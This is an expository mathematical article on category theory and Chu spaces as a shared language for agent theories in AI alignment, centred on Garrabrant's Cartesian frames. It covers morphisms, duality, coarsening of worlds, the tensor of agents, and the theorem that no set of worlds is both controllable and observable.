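# Category theory and Chu spaces as a common language for theories of agency

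## What would a common language for theories of agency have to do?

Category theory is a branch of mathematics that describes objects by the arrows between them instead of by what they contain. It dates from the 1940s, and mathematicians use it to move problems from one field, such as geometry, into another, such as algebra. A theory of agency is a mathematical model of something that has options, beliefs or goals and acts in an environment. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, have built several such theories on different mathematical foundations, and some have proposed category theory as the language that could connect the theories.

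The differences begin with what each theory takes as basic:

- Cartesian frames: Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, start from a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a function that gives a possible world for each pair (mathematicians know this structure as a Chu space).
- Finite factored sets: Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, starts from a finite set together with a way of writing it as a product of independent factors.
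- Infra-Bayesianism: Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give the agent a set of rescaled probability distributions with offsets, and the agent judges each policy by the worst member of the set.
- Natural latents: Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from the hidden variables that a Bayesian agent uses to explain what it observes, such as the temperature behind the motions of a gas.
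- AIXI: this idealised reward-maximising agent averages over all the programs that could be its environment and, as *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) sets out, halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length.

A theorem proved in one of these settings has hypotheses whose terms often have no counterpart in another. For example, the main result of Wentworth and Lorell concerns two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to a pair of observables. Each has a latent variable that makes the two observables independent. Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses, exactly when each observable alone determines hers. For two infra-Bayesian agents, the first hypothesis is already ambiguous, because each agent has a set of evaluators instead of a single distribution. An evaluator has the form a(f)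 = λE_μ[f] + b, where f is the payoff, μ a probability distribution, λ a scale and b an offset. "The same probabilities" could mean the same set, or only the same worst-case value for every payoff. Independence also has several inequivalent versions once a set replaces a single distribution. Each choice yields a different conjecture, and the original proof settles none of them beyond the case where every set has one member.

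Factored sets and AIXI are also hard to combine. Garrabrant proves that conditional orthogonality, a purely combinatorial relation between partitions, holds exactly when the partitions are conditionally independent under every probability distribution that respects the factors. The proof requires a finite set, but AIXI's histories are infinite sequences, and its hypotheses need not be probability distributions. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) give a small example in which the first symbol is 0 with weight 1/4 and 1 with weight 1/4, so half of the probability is missing. They call such a defective distribution a semimeasure. AIXI cannot discard semimeasures, because no algorithm can tell which programs produce them.

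Shared words don't help much either, because different theories use them in different senses. In Cartesian frames, "duality" means swapping agent and environment by transposing a matrix, while in factored sets it means the parallel between dividing a set into disjoint parts and writing it as a product. Garrabrant warns in a footnote that "factorize" means different things in Judea Pearl's theory of causation and in factored sets.

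At least one related link has been proved. Wyeth and Hutter translate a semimeasure into the set of all probability distributions that give every event at least as much weight as the semimeasure does, so the missing half can be distributed in any way. Sets of this kind, called credal sets, are standard in the theory of imprecise probability and look much like infra-Bayesian beliefs. But Aryal and colleagues stress that infra-Bayesianism is not just credal sets, because it also has the offset b, which is 0 throughout in a credal set. When an infra-Bayesian agent learns something, it moves the value of the ruled-out branches into b, so the two theories differ from then on.

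### The basic concepts

Most of the definitions and examples that follow come from Perrone (2019), in *Notes on Category Theory*.

A category consists of objects and arrows. Every arrow has a source and a target, every object has an identity arrow, and an arrow f from X to Y composes with an arrow g from Y to Z to give an arrow g∘f from X to Z. Composing an arrow with an identity leaves it unchanged, and h∘(g∘f) = (h∘g)∘f. Sets and functions form a category. So do the goods in a shop, with one arrow from x to y whenever x costs no more than y. These arrows compose because if x costs no more than y, and y costs no more than z, then x costs no more than z.

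A functor F is a map from one category to another that sends objects to objects and arrows to arrows, with F(id) = id and F(g∘f) = F(g)∘F(f). The power set is a functor from sets to sets. It sends X to the collection of its subsets, and it sends a function f to the rule "apply f to every element of the subset". Differentiation is also a functor when the objects are spaces with a chosen point, and F(g∘f) = F(g)∘F(f) is then the chain rule.

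A natural transformation compares two functors F and G between the same categories. For every object X, it picks an arrow from F(X) to G(X), so that applying the picked arrow before or after any arrow f gives the same result. For example, sending each element x to the one-element subset {x} is a natural transformation from the identity functor to the power set functor. Mapping x to f(x) and then forming {f(x)} gives the same subset as forming {x} and then applying f to its elements. In practice, "natural" means that the construction involves no arbitrary choice. A finite-dimensional vector space has the same dimension as its dual, but matching the two requires choosing a basis, so that match is not natural.

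An equivalence of categories is a pair of functors, one in each direction, that undo each other up to natural isomorphism. The standard example is the equivalence between the category of matrices and the category of finite-dimensional vector spaces and linear maps. A functor gives an equivalence exactly when it is faithful (it sends different arrows with the same source and target to different arrows), full (every arrow between the images of two objects comes from an arrow between those objects), and every object in the target category is isomorphic to the image of some object.

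An adjunction is a looser relation. It is a pair of functors, F one way and G back, with a natural one-to-one match between arrows F(X) → Y and arrows X → G(Y). For example, F could take a region S of the plane to its convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains it, and G could take a convex region C to itself, considered just as a region. The match then means that the hull of S lies inside C exactly when S does.

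Reversing every arrow in a category gives another category, called its opposite. Any statement that holds in all categories therefore still holds with its arrows reversed, a principle called duality. For example, an initial object has exactly one arrow to every object, and a terminal object has exactly one arrow from every object, so a proof that any two terminal objects are isomorphic also shows that any two initial objects are. In the shop, where arrows run from cheaper items to more expensive ones, any item with the lowest price is initial and any item with the highest price is terminal.

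Many models of agents also need processes to run side by side. A monoidal category has an operation ⊗ that places objects, and arrows, next to each other, as well as a unit object that adds nothing. Sets with ordered pairs are an example. Fong and Spivak (2018), in *Seven Sketches in Compositionality*, observe that much of applied category theory begins with monoidal categories. A string diagram is a picture of arrows in such a category, with a box for each process and a wire for each system. Its main advantage is that both sides of some equations become the same drawing, which is why *String Diagrams for Quantum Foundations, Computing and Natural Language Processing* (2026) describes such equations as automatic. One of them is the interchange law, (h⊗i)∘(f⊗g) = (h∘f)⊗(i∘g). Let f double a number and h add one, while g changes the sign and i squares. Starting from the pair (3, 4), one can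 run f and g together and then h and i together, or run f then h on 3 before running g then i on 4, and the result is (7, 16) either way.

### A theorem that crosses

According to *Category theory*, a GreaterWrong wiki entry written for the LessWrong community, functors and adjunctions allow "theorems to be translated across domains". The hope for agent theory rests on this claim, which holds in a textbook case from topology.

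Let S¹ be a circle, D² the disc it bounds, and i the inclusion of the circle in the disc. A retraction is a continuous map r from the disc to the circle that fixes every boundary point, so that r∘i is the identity on the circle. It seems clear that no such map exists, since it would have to tear the disc somewhere, but a direct proof is awkward because there are infinitely many continuous maps and no obvious property to check for each one.

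The fundamental group, written π₁, turns the question into algebra. Its elements are the loops in a space that start and end at a chosen base point, with two loops counted as the same if one deforms continuously into the other. Two loops are combined by following one and then the other. Loops on the circle are classified by how many times they wind round and in which direction, so π₁(S¹) is the group of integers, ℤ. In the disc, every loop shrinks to a point, so π₁(D²) is the trivial group, 0. Continuous maps send loops to loops, which makes π₁ a functor from spaces with a base point to groups.

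Suppose now that a retraction r existed.

1. By definition, r∘i is the identity on S¹.
2. Since π₁ is a functor, π₁(r)∘π₁(i) is the identity on ℤ.
3. But this composite runs ℤ → 0 → ℤ, so it sends every integer to 0.
4. The identity sends 1 to 1, which is a contradiction, so r does not exist.

*The fundamental group and covering spaces* (2011) derives Brouwer's fixed point theorem this way. If a continuous map f from the disc to itself moved every point, one could draw the ray from f(x) through x to the boundary, and sending each x to that boundary point would be a retraction.

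Step 2 works because "has a left inverse" is an equation between composites, and every functor preserves such equations. Functors don't always preserve injectivity. For example, the inclusion i is injective, but π₁(i) sends all of ℤ to the identity element. Perrone gives more examples of this kind and uses them to show that a map has no left inverse, since a map that had one would stay injective under the functor. Step 3 works because the question is easier to answer for groups. The only homomorphism from ℤ to ℤ that goes through the trivial group sends everything to 0, so it clearly isn't the identity. A functor into a category as complicated as topological spaces could have translated the question correctly and left it just as hard.

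An algebraic obstruction rules out a retraction, but the lack of an obstruction doesn't prove that one exists. The solid ball in three dimensions and its boundary sphere both have trivial fundamental group, so π₁ can't rule out a retraction of the ball onto the sphere. No such retraction exists, but proving this requires a different functor. *Topological methods in moduli theory* (2014) uses homology groups, which handle every dimension at once.

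### Dictionary, embedding, transported theorem

People who say that two theories are "the same in categorical terms" may mean any of three things, and each requires very different evidence.

The weakest is a dictionary, a correspondence between the terms of two formalisms with no theorem attached. *Physics, Topology, Logic and Computation* (2009) contains a well-known one, a table introduced as a "guess" that matches notions from those four fields with notions from category theory. A dictionary needs only evidence that the paired terms play similar roles in a fair number of examples. It helps people read each other's work and suggests conjectures, but it can fail as soon as someone relies on it. For example, pairing each set with the group of its permutations is a plausible entry, but a function from X to Y gives no sensible map from the permutations of X to those of Y, so the pairing does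 not become a functor in any useful way.

An embedding is a proved functor or equivalence that represents the objects of one formalism inside another. It is stronger than a dictionary because it must match arrows as well as objects, and it always yields a dictionary. Establishing one requires an explicit rule for objects and arrows and a proof that the rule preserves identities and composition. A functor can meet these requirements and still preserve almost nothing, as when it sends every object to one point and every arrow to that point's identity, so it also matters how much structure a functor loses. The functor from matrices to linear maps loses nothing, while π₁ assigns the same group to a disc and a single point. Among the agent theories, Aryal and colleagues come close to an embedding by showing that infra-Bayesian updating reduces to Bayes' rule if every belief set has a single minimal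 point and all remaining uncertainty is ordinary probability. They do not state this as a functor, which would require choosing arrows on both sides.

A transported theorem is a result about one formalism obtained by carrying over a result proved in another. The missing retraction is a model example. To establish a case, one has to name the original theorem and the functor, prove that the functor respects the properties the theorem mentions, and state the resulting theorem in the second formalism. An embedding supplies a functor but does not by itself transport any theorems. Even an equivalence carries over only statements that can be phrased in terms of objects, arrows and composition, without asking whether two objects are literally equal. For example, "There is exactly one object of each dimension" is true of the category of matrices and false of the equivalent category of finite-dimensional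 vector spaces. One can transport a claim that an agent is rational or controllable only after stating it in a form that the functor respects.

Whether a result counts as transported can also depend on how people reached it. Wyeth and Hutter prove a lemma that relates two ways of integrating against a semimeasure, and they note that it is also a special case of earlier work on non-additive set functions. The lemma could therefore have been carried over from imprecise probability to AIXI, but they had an easy proof of their own and did not need to do this. A common language deserves more credit when the direct proof is missing or much harder, as it was for the disc.

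## How does a Chu space become a model of an agent?

The mathematics of Cartesian frames is about forty years older than their use as models of agents. In 1979 Michael Barr published a book on star-autonomous categories, which are monoidal categories where every object has a dual and taking the dual twice gives back the original object. De Paiva and Pratt (2006), in their *Preface* to a journal volume on Chu spaces, report that Barr knew only about half a dozen natural examples and wanted many more. He proposed a recipe for producing them, and a student, Po-Hsiang Chu, worked out the details in a master's thesis. According to nLab's *Chu construction*, the recipe starts from a closed symmetric monoidal category. Roughly, this is a category where the order in which objects are combined doesn't matter and the arrows between two objects themselves form an object. Sets, combined by forming ordered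 pairs, qualify, and only this case matters for agents.

A Chu space over a set K consists of two sets, A and X, and a function r that assigns an element of K to each pair (a, x). It can be written as a matrix with a row for each element of A, a column for each element of X, and entries from K.

In 1991 Yves Lafont and Thomas Streicher used these matrices, which they called games, to interpret linear logic, a logic that keeps track of how often a proof uses each premise. Vaughan Pratt, working with Vineet Gupta, used them to model processes that run at the same time. Pratt recalls that Barr suggested the name "Chu space" in an email. Jon Barwise and Jerry Seligman independently arrived at the same structure in a 1997 book on information flow.

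### Pratt's universality result

*The notion of Chu space* (Pratt, 1997) presents Chu spaces as topological spaces with fewer rules. A topological space is a set of points with a chosen collection of subsets, called open sets. One can write it as a matrix over {0, 1}, with a row for each point, a column for each open set, and a 1 wherever the point lies in the open set. Chu spaces drop the rules about which collections of open sets are allowed, and they permit more than two degrees of membership. A continuous function sends points forward, and the preimage of every open set in the target is an open set in the source. Maps of Chu spaces work the same way, sending rows forward and columns backward.

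Chu spaces have few rules but can represent most of algebra. A k-ary relational structure is a set with a relation that holds or fails for each list of k elements, and a homomorphism is a function that preserves the relation. *Rational Mechanics and Natural Mathematics* (Pratt, 1995) states the universality result that, for every k, the category of k-ary relational structures and their homomorphisms embeds fully in the category of Chu spaces over 2^k, the set of strings of k bits. The embedding keeps the underlying set, so the elements of the structure become the rows of the matrix.

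Directed graphs are the case k = 2. The columns are all pairs of vertex sets (S, T) such that no edge runs from S to T. A vertex's entry in each column has two bits, which record whether the vertex is in S and whether it is in T. Let f be a function from the vertices of a graph G to those of a graph H.

- If f preserves edges, the preimage of every column of H is a column of G, because an edge between the two preimages would map to an edge from S to T.
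- If f breaks an edge, then G has an edge from a to b and H has none from f(a) to f(b). The pair ({f(a)}, {f(b)}) is then a column of H, but an edge crosses its preimage, so the preimage is not a column of G.

The maps between the two matrices are therefore exactly the graph homomorphisms. Group multiplication is a relation xy = z among three elements, so groups need k = 3 and embed in Chu spaces over a set of eight values. Pratt (1998) adds in *Universal topology* that every small category embeds fully in Chu spaces over its own set of arrows.

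These are embeddings in the strict sense, with a functor and a proof. But they make the statement "an agent is a Chu space" much less informative than it sounds. A group is also a Chu space over eight values, and hence formally a Cartesian frame over eight worlds, although nobody would describe its elements as options. Whether a Chu space models an agent therefore depends on how we interpret its matrix.

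### Frames and morphisms

In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant (2020) interprets a Chu space as a model of an agent, called a Cartesian frame. A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds is a triple C = (A, E, ·), where A is the set of the agent's options, E is the set of the environment's options, and · is the function that assigns a world a·e to each pair (a, e). Garrabrant describes the elements of A as the possible ways for the agent to be and avoids calling them actions. A single element can be a whole policy.

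A morphism from C = (A, E, ·) to D = (B, F, ⋆) is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that

a·h(f) = g(a)⋆f for every a in A and every f in F.

To compose two morphisms, one composes the forward maps in the usual order and the backward maps in the opposite order. Frames over W and their morphisms then form a category, Chu(W).

The second map runs backward because the equation involves an option a of C's agent and an option f of D's environment, which belong to different frames and can't be combined directly. The first map carries a forward into D, where it can be combined with f, and the second carries f back into C, where it can be combined with a. The equation requires both combinations to give the same world. In *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* (2020), Garrabrant describes a morphism as an interface through which C's agent plays D's game while everything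 it encounters looks like something from its own game.

Because the map on environments, h, runs backward from F to E, every column of D has to match some column of C. If h instead ran forward from E to F, with the condition a·e = g(a)⋆h(e), any column of D outside the image of h would be unconstrained, and D could contain a disaster with no counterpart in C.

### The driver

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the definition with a driver choosing a road. The seaside road has a view in the sun but not under cloud, and it is slow in the rain. The highway is fast in any weather. Later the driver discovers a country road that is just as fast and always has a view. The entries show how much the driver likes each outcome.

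| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country road (second frame only) | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Let C be the frame with the first two rows and D the frame with all three. The seaside road and the highway are a_s and a_h in C, and the three roads in D are b_s, b_h and b_c. The weather is e_r, e_c or e_s in C and f_r, f_c or f_s in D. The obvious morphism sends each road in C to the same road in D, and each kind of weather in D to the same weather in C. There are six equations to check, one for each pair of a road a in C and a kind of weather f in D.

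| a and f | a·h(f), computed in C | g(a)⋆f, computed in D |
|---|---|---|
| a_s, f_r | a_s·e_r = 1 | b_s⋆f_r = 1 |
| a_s, f_c | a_s·e_c = 5 | b_s⋆f_c = 5 |
| a_s, f_s | a_s·e_s = 7 | b_s⋆f_s = 7 |
| a_h, f_r | a_h·e_r = 5 | b_h⋆f_r = 5 |
| a_h, f_c | a_h·e_c = 5 | b_h⋆f_c = 5 |
| a_h, f_s | a_h·e_s = 5 | b_h⋆f_s = 5 |

Nothing in C maps to the country road, so it appears in none of them. There is no morphism in the other direction, because the country road would have to map to a row of C, the equation would require that row to contain a 6, and C contains no 6.

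Suppose D had a fourth column, a flood, in which the seaside road and the highway both score 0. A morphism would have to send the flood to a column of C with two zeros, and C has no such column, so no morphism would exist. If the weather were instead mapped forward, from C to D, no column of C would have to map to the flood, and the map would still pass the same six checks.

A second, less obvious morphism from C to D sends both roads to the highway and every kind of weather back to cloud. All six equations become 5 = 5, because the seaside road under cloud scores the same as the highway. So the existence of a morphism can depend on a coincidence in the entries, and it can mean less than one might expect.

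*Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* proposes that a morphism from C to D means D's agent is at least as strong as C's. D's agent can match anything C's agent does, just as the driver who knows about the country road can still take the highway. An agent also gets stronger in this sense when its environment has fewer options. If a forecast rules out rain, there is a morphism from C to the same frame without the rain column.

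Garrabrant warns that this reading mixes two kinds of strength, and gives an example with two frames. The first has two rows and two columns, and its agent and environment reach a special world only if both choose to cooperate; otherwise they reach a default world. The second has the default world as its only entry. There is a morphism from the first frame to the second, because the second is the first plus a promise by the environment not to cooperate. There is also a morphism back, because the first frame's agent has an extra option. Each agent is therefore "at least as strong" as the other, although only the first can ever reach the special world. Garrabrant also conjectures that deciding whether any morphism exists between two given frames may be NP-complete, which would make an efficient general method unlikely.

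De Paiva and Pratt report Johan van Benthem's result that the statements preserved by morphisms are, up to equivalence, exactly the first-order statements that quantify universally over one of the two sets and existentially over the other. "Some road scores 5 in every weather" has this form. It is true in C because of the highway, so the morphism guarantees that it is also true in D. "Every road scores 5 in some weather" swaps the two quantifiers, and it is true in C but false in D.

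### Transposing a frame

Transposing the matrix of a frame C gives its dual, written C*. For the driver, this gives a frame whose agent picks the weather and whose environment picks the road:

| | Seaside | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1 | 5 |
| Cloud | 5 | 5 |
| Sun | 7 | 5 |

Transposition turns a morphism (g, h) from C to D into the morphism (h, g) from D* to C*, with the same six equations except that their sides are exchanged. It is therefore a functor from Chu(W) to its opposite, and it is an isomorphism because transposing twice changes nothing. So reversing the arrows in a theorem about frames gives a second theorem about frames, with the agent and the environment swapped.

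In the sum of two frames C and D, the agent picks an option from either frame, and the environment must have a response ready for both. In Garrabrant's example, "Rebecca the chess player" and "Rebecca the food-eater" are two frames, and their sum is the Rebecca who can choose between playing chess and having lunch. Transposing both frames, taking the sum and transposing back gives the product, where the environment chooses the frame and the agent needs a plan for each. These are the coproduct and product of category theory, so a proof about one also covers the other.

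### Merging duplicates

A frame may list the same option twice. Suppose the driver's frame has separate rows for the left and right lanes of the highway, and both score 5 in every kind of weather. Garrabrant and colleagues treat these rows as the same act, and they also treat identical columns as duplicates. A frame without duplicates is biextensional. Merging all the duplicate rows and columns of a frame gives its biextensional collapse, and two frames are biextensionally equivalent when their collapses are the same except for their row and column labels. In most of the theory, equivalent frames are interchangeable.

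The paper also proves that defining equivalence purely by morphisms gives the same result. Two morphisms (g₀, h₀) and (g₁, h₁) between the same frames are homotopic if the mixed pair (g₀, h₁) is also a morphism. Two frames are equivalent exactly when there are morphisms in both directions whose composites, in either order, are homotopic to the identity. In the lane example, one morphism sends both lanes to the single highway, and another sends the highway back to the left lane. Their composite moves the right lane to the left, so it isn't the identity, but it is homotopic to it because both lanes lead to the same worlds. The choice of the left lane is arbitrary, and the general proof likewise picks one member of each group of duplicates. The two cooperation frames are not equivalent, because the large one has no duplicates to merge and so can't be reduced to a single entry.

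### Coarser worlds

Whether two rows are duplicates depends on how much detail the worlds include. Let p be a function from W to a set V of coarser descriptions. Applying p to every entry turns a frame over W into a frame over V. Morphisms keep the same g and h, since applying p to both sides of a true equation leaves it true. This gives a functor p° from Chu(W) to Chu(V).

In the 2021 paper's example, an agent gets a snack, and the worlds are o (an orange), a (an apple) and c (chocolate). The columns show which snacks are available: only oranges, only apples, oranges and chocolate, or apples and chocolate. The agent either asks for chocolate or doesn't.

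| | Oranges | Apples | Oranges and chocolate | Apples and chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks | o | a | c | c |
| Doesn't ask | o | a | o | a |

All four columns differ, so there is nothing to merge. Now let p record only how much the agent enjoys the snack, with p(o) = p(a) = 2 and p(c) = 3. The top row becomes 2, 2, 3, 3 and the bottom row 2, 2, 2, 2. The first two columns are now identical, as are the last two, and the collapse is a smaller problem:

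| | Fruit only | Fruit and chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Asks | 2 | 3 |
| Doesn't ask | 2 | 2 |

The kind of fruit no longer appears because it doesn't affect enjoyment. Frames that are equivalent over W stay equivalent after coarsening to V, but frames that are not equivalent over W can become equivalent over V.

Coarsening can also create morphisms. The driver's matrix is already coarse because its entries are scores. If they were full descriptions of each trip, the seaside road under cloud and the highway in the sun would be different worlds, and the second morphism from C to D would not exist. The functor p° is faithful but not always full, so a comparison between two agents may hold at one level of description and fail at a finer one.

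Going from coarse worlds to fine ones involves a choice, because a score of 2 could mean an orange or an apple. Garrabrant and colleagues let the environment make this choice by picking a function from scores back to snacks. Two such functions agree with p. Both send 3 to chocolate, but one sends 2 to the orange and the other sends 2 to the apple. Each column of the small matrix therefore becomes two columns, and the result is the original four-column frame in a different order. Refining doesn't always recover the original frame. If the original had contained only the two orange columns, it would have collapsed to the same small matrix, and refining that matrix would have added columns with apples. The theory's definition of a subagent is based on the same construction, with one agent's options as the coarse worlds.

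### What Garrabrant added

Most of this mathematics was already standard, including the definition of a morphism, the duality, the sums and products, and the link to linear logic. Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* explains that the new name for Chu spaces marks an interpretation, which also draws attention to different mathematical questions.

Pratt notes that work on Chu spaces usually keeps the set of values K fixed, because the category loses some of its algebraic structure when K varies. For a theory of agents, changing K is essential, since people describe the same situation in more or less detail. Researchers who model agents also ask what an agent can bring about, what it can base its choices on, and when one agent is part of another, which someone using Chu spaces for topology would have little reason to ask.

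The main thing Cartesian frames add to Chu spaces is the reading of rows as free choices. Lafont and Streicher had earlier read the matrix as the payoffs of a two-person game. Pratt's *Rational Mechanics and Natural Mathematics* used Chu spaces to address Descartes' problem of how mind and body interact, with A as the body and X as the mind. All the points of the body exist together, while the mind occupies one state at a time, chosen from a "menu". The set that does the choosing is therefore the one that would be the environment in a Cartesian frame. Any Chu space can be transposed, so the mathematics gives no reason to prefer either assignment of roles. Garrabrant's name refers instead to Descartes' clean separation of agent from environment, which a frame treats as one of many ways to divide up the world.

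The definitions leave open what counts as an agent. In the transposed driver frame, the weather is the agent and chooses between rain, cloud and sun, and this frame satisfies every definition that the original does. A frame describes the options of something we have already decided to treat as an agent, and it cannot be used to test whether that decision was right.

The word "possible" may also mean different things for the agent and the environment. Garrabrant points out that the agent's options are things it could do, while the environment's options may only express the agent's uncertainty. Transposing then swaps "I could do X" with "the world could be Y", which turns a theorem about choices into a theorem about uncertainty. The new theorem may not make sense under that interpretation, so we have to judge each case separately.

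A frame also assigns a world to every combination of a row and a column, as if the agent and its environment chose independently. This assumption is questionable in Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put a large prize in an opaque box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone, and a second box always holds a small sum. Garrabrant and colleagues write the problem with two rows, for taking one box or both, and two columns, for a full or an empty opaque box. Taking both boxes is then better in each column. But *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* also allows an environment to represent how the world depends on what the agent does. If the predictor is perfect, the frame then has only one column, where taking one box yields the large prize and taking both yields the small sum. Both matrices are valid frames, but they favour opposite choices. Most of the dispute about Newcomb's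 problem is over which matrix is right, and this has to be settled before the theory can be applied.

### Time, probability and preference

Garrabrant left three familiar ingredients out of the definition on purpose.

A frame does not represent time, so its options may describe a single moment or a whole year. Game theorists lose similar information when they convert a game from extensive form, which shows it as a tree of moves, to normal form, which shows it as a matrix of complete strategies. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects. In normal form, the second player's options are complete rules for which offers to accept, and the order of moves is no longer explicit. Garrabrant describes much of the project as an attempt to recover the tree from the matrix. The hope is to derive time, inputs and outputs from patterns among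 the matrix entries, so that these notions depend less on exactly where one draws the line between agent and environment.

The driver's matrix also contains no probabilities. It doesn't show how likely rain is, so we can't use it to work out which road has the highest expected score. Garrabrant and colleagues list a probability measure over environments as future work, and note that it would let them describe an agent that maximises expected utility.

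Preference is missing even though the driver's entries are numbers, because the numbers are used only as labels. Replacing every 7 with a 2 in both frames would leave the same morphisms, although the seaside road would no longer be the best choice in the sun. The country road scores higher than the highway in every weather, but the definition can't express that either, because W has no order. Garrabrant and colleagues expect utility to be easier to add than probability, and they see the snack example as a step towards adding it. A close relative of the Chu construction, from Valeria de Paiva's 1988 thesis, replaces the equation in the definition of a morphism with an inequality, which de Paiva read as logical implication. Cartesian frames keep the equation, so no morphism can send the highway to the country road, but one could if the definition required only a·h(f) ≤ g(a)⋆f for the driver's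 scores, since 5 ≤ 6 in every weather.

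## What has been proved about agents with Cartesian frames?

The theorems about Cartesian frames concern how agents combine, what they can bring about, what they can react to, and when one agent is part of another. Most of the proofs are short and use only the matrix.

### Combining two agents

Take two very small frames. In the first it is raining, and an agent either carries an umbrella or doesn't, so the matrix has one column with the entries ur (umbrella, rain) and nr (no umbrella, rain). In the second it is sunny, and the entries are us and ns. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* uses this pair to illustrate the product, written &, where the environment picks the frame and the agent needs a plan for both:

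| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry | ur | us |
| Never carry | nr | ns |
| Carry only in rain | ur | ns |
| Carry only in sun | nr | us |

In the sum, written ⊕, the agent picks the frame instead. Each frame here has only one column, so the sum has a single column with the four entries ur, nr, us and ns, and its agent chooses the weather as well as the umbrella.

Neither operation describes two people acting together. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames*, another post in Garrabrant's original sequence, introduces the tensor ⊗ to do this. Let C = (A, E, ·) be Alice's frame and D = (B, F, ⋆) be Bob's. In C ⊗ D, the team's options are the pairs (a, b). Bob is part of Alice's environment and Alice is part of Bob's, so each possible environment for the team is a pair of functions, g from A to F and h from B to E, where g turns Alice's choice into an environment for Bob and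 h turns Bob's choice into an environment for Alice. The two frames must give the same world, so a·h(b) = b⋆g(a) for every a and b. These pairs of functions are exactly the morphisms from C to the transpose of D.

In the post's example, Jack, Kate and Luke vote on whether to have a party, and a world records who votes in favour. Jack's frame is:

| | No one else in favour | Kate | Luke | Kate and Luke |
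|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack in favour | J | JK | JL | JKL |
| Jack against | nobody | K | L | KL |

Kate's frame has the same form with the names swapped. There are 16 possible functions g and 16 possible functions h, but only two of the 256 pairs satisfy the equation. Suppose g sends "Jack in favour" to the column of Kate's frame where only Jack is in favour. If Kate votes in favour, the world is JK, so h must send that vote to the "Kate" column of Jack's frame. If she votes against, the world is J, so h must send that vote to the first column. The world is then K when Jack votes against and Kate in favour, which fixes the rest of g. Luke votes against throughout this solution and in favour throughout the other.

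| | Luke against | Luke in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Both in favour | JK | JKL |
| Only Jack | J | JL |
| Only Kate | K | KL |
| Neither | nobody | L |

This is the transpose of Luke's own frame, as it should be, since Luke is all that remains outside the team.

The tensor only makes sense for agents that don't overlap. If Alice has an option that guarantees something and Bob has an option that guarantees its opposite, no pair of functions can satisfy the equation for those two options, so the team's frame has no columns. The same happens to most agents teamed with themselves, because such a team could decide both to carry the umbrella and to leave it at home.

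The tensor also depends on how finely the worlds are described. Suppose a majority vote decides whether the party happens, and the worlds record only that outcome. Coarsening the team's frame gives two columns, one for each of Luke's votes. But coarsening Jack's and Kate's frames first and then taking the tensor gives six. The extra four include a column where the party never happens and one where Jack alone decides. They appear because the tensor includes every way the two agents could fit into each other's environments, and Jack's coarse frame, once duplicates are merged, is the same as it would be under a different system, where a coin decides between majority rule and letting one voter dictate the result. The functor that coarsens worlds preserves sums and products, so facts about them still hold at the coarser level, but facts about teams may not.

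All these operations match connectives of linear logic:

| Linear logic | Frames |
|---|---|
| Negation | Transpose the matrix |
| Additive disjunction, ⊕ | The agent chooses the frame |
| Additive conjunction, & | The environment chooses the frame |
| Multiplicative conjunction, ⊗ | Two agents act as a team |
| Multiplicative disjunction, ⅋ ("par") | Two environments act as a team |
| Linear implication, ⊸ | The agent chooses a morphism from C to D |

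The laws match as well. For example, ⊗ distributes over ⊕, which means that giving a partner to someone who can choose between two roles is the same as offering a choice between two teams. Frames form a model of linear logic, so a proof in that logic that C implies D yields a morphism from C to D. This could in principle be used to transfer theorems from linear logic to frames, but Garrabrant and colleagues leave it to future work. The table also includes the par of two frames, which has little meaning for agents because it is trivial whenever any fact about the world is settled outside both agents, as is the case for nearly every realistic pair.

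### Control and observation

Garrabrant describes an agent's powers using sets of worlds. Let S be a set of worlds, such as all worlds where the agent carries an umbrella.

- S is ensurable if some row of the matrix lies entirely inside S.
- S is preventable if some row lies entirely outside S.
- S is controllable if it is both ensurable and preventable.
- S is observable if, for any two options a₀ and a₁, the agent has an option a that follows the policy "if S, do a₀; otherwise do a₁". This means that a·e = a₀·e whenever a·e is in S, and a·e = a₁·e whenever a·e is outside S.

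In the four-row umbrella frame, the agent controls whether it carries the umbrella and observes whether it rains. Without the last two rows, it can't observe the rain, because none of its remaining options depends on the weather. If we add a third column, in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born, every row of that column contains the same world m. The agent then controls nothing, because any set it can ensure must contain m, and it can't prevent a set that contains m.

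**Theorem.** If the environment has at least one option, no set of worlds is both controllable and observable.

*Proof.* Suppose S is both, and pick any option e of the environment.

1. S is preventable, so there is an option a₀ with a₀·e outside S.
2. S is ensurable, so there is an option a₁ with a₁·e inside S.
3. S is observable, so there is an option a that follows the policy "if S, do a₀; otherwise do a₁".
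4. If a·e is in S, then a·e = a₀·e, which is outside S.
5. If a·e is outside S, then a·e = a₁·e, which is inside S.

Both cases are contradictory, so S can't be both. ∎

The environment must have at least one option because step 1 uses a column. In a frame with rows but no columns, every set is vacuously both controllable and observable.

Since the argument uses only one column, it proves the stronger result that if S is observable, every column lies entirely inside S or entirely outside it, so the environment alone determines whether S happens. The converse is false. In the two-row umbrella frame, the environment determines the weather, but the agent can't react to it. The stronger result also implies that an agent can ensure an observable S only if S was inevitable anyway.

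The theorem applies to an agent that predicts its own choice. Suppose the agent reads a forecast, which is always right, of whether it will take the umbrella. Reading the forecast amounts to observing S, the set of worlds in which it takes the umbrella. To observe S, the agent would need an option that leaves the umbrella when the forecast is "take" and takes it when the forecast is "leave", and no world could result from that option. An agent that controls whether it takes the umbrella therefore can't respond in every possible way to an infallible forecast of that choice.

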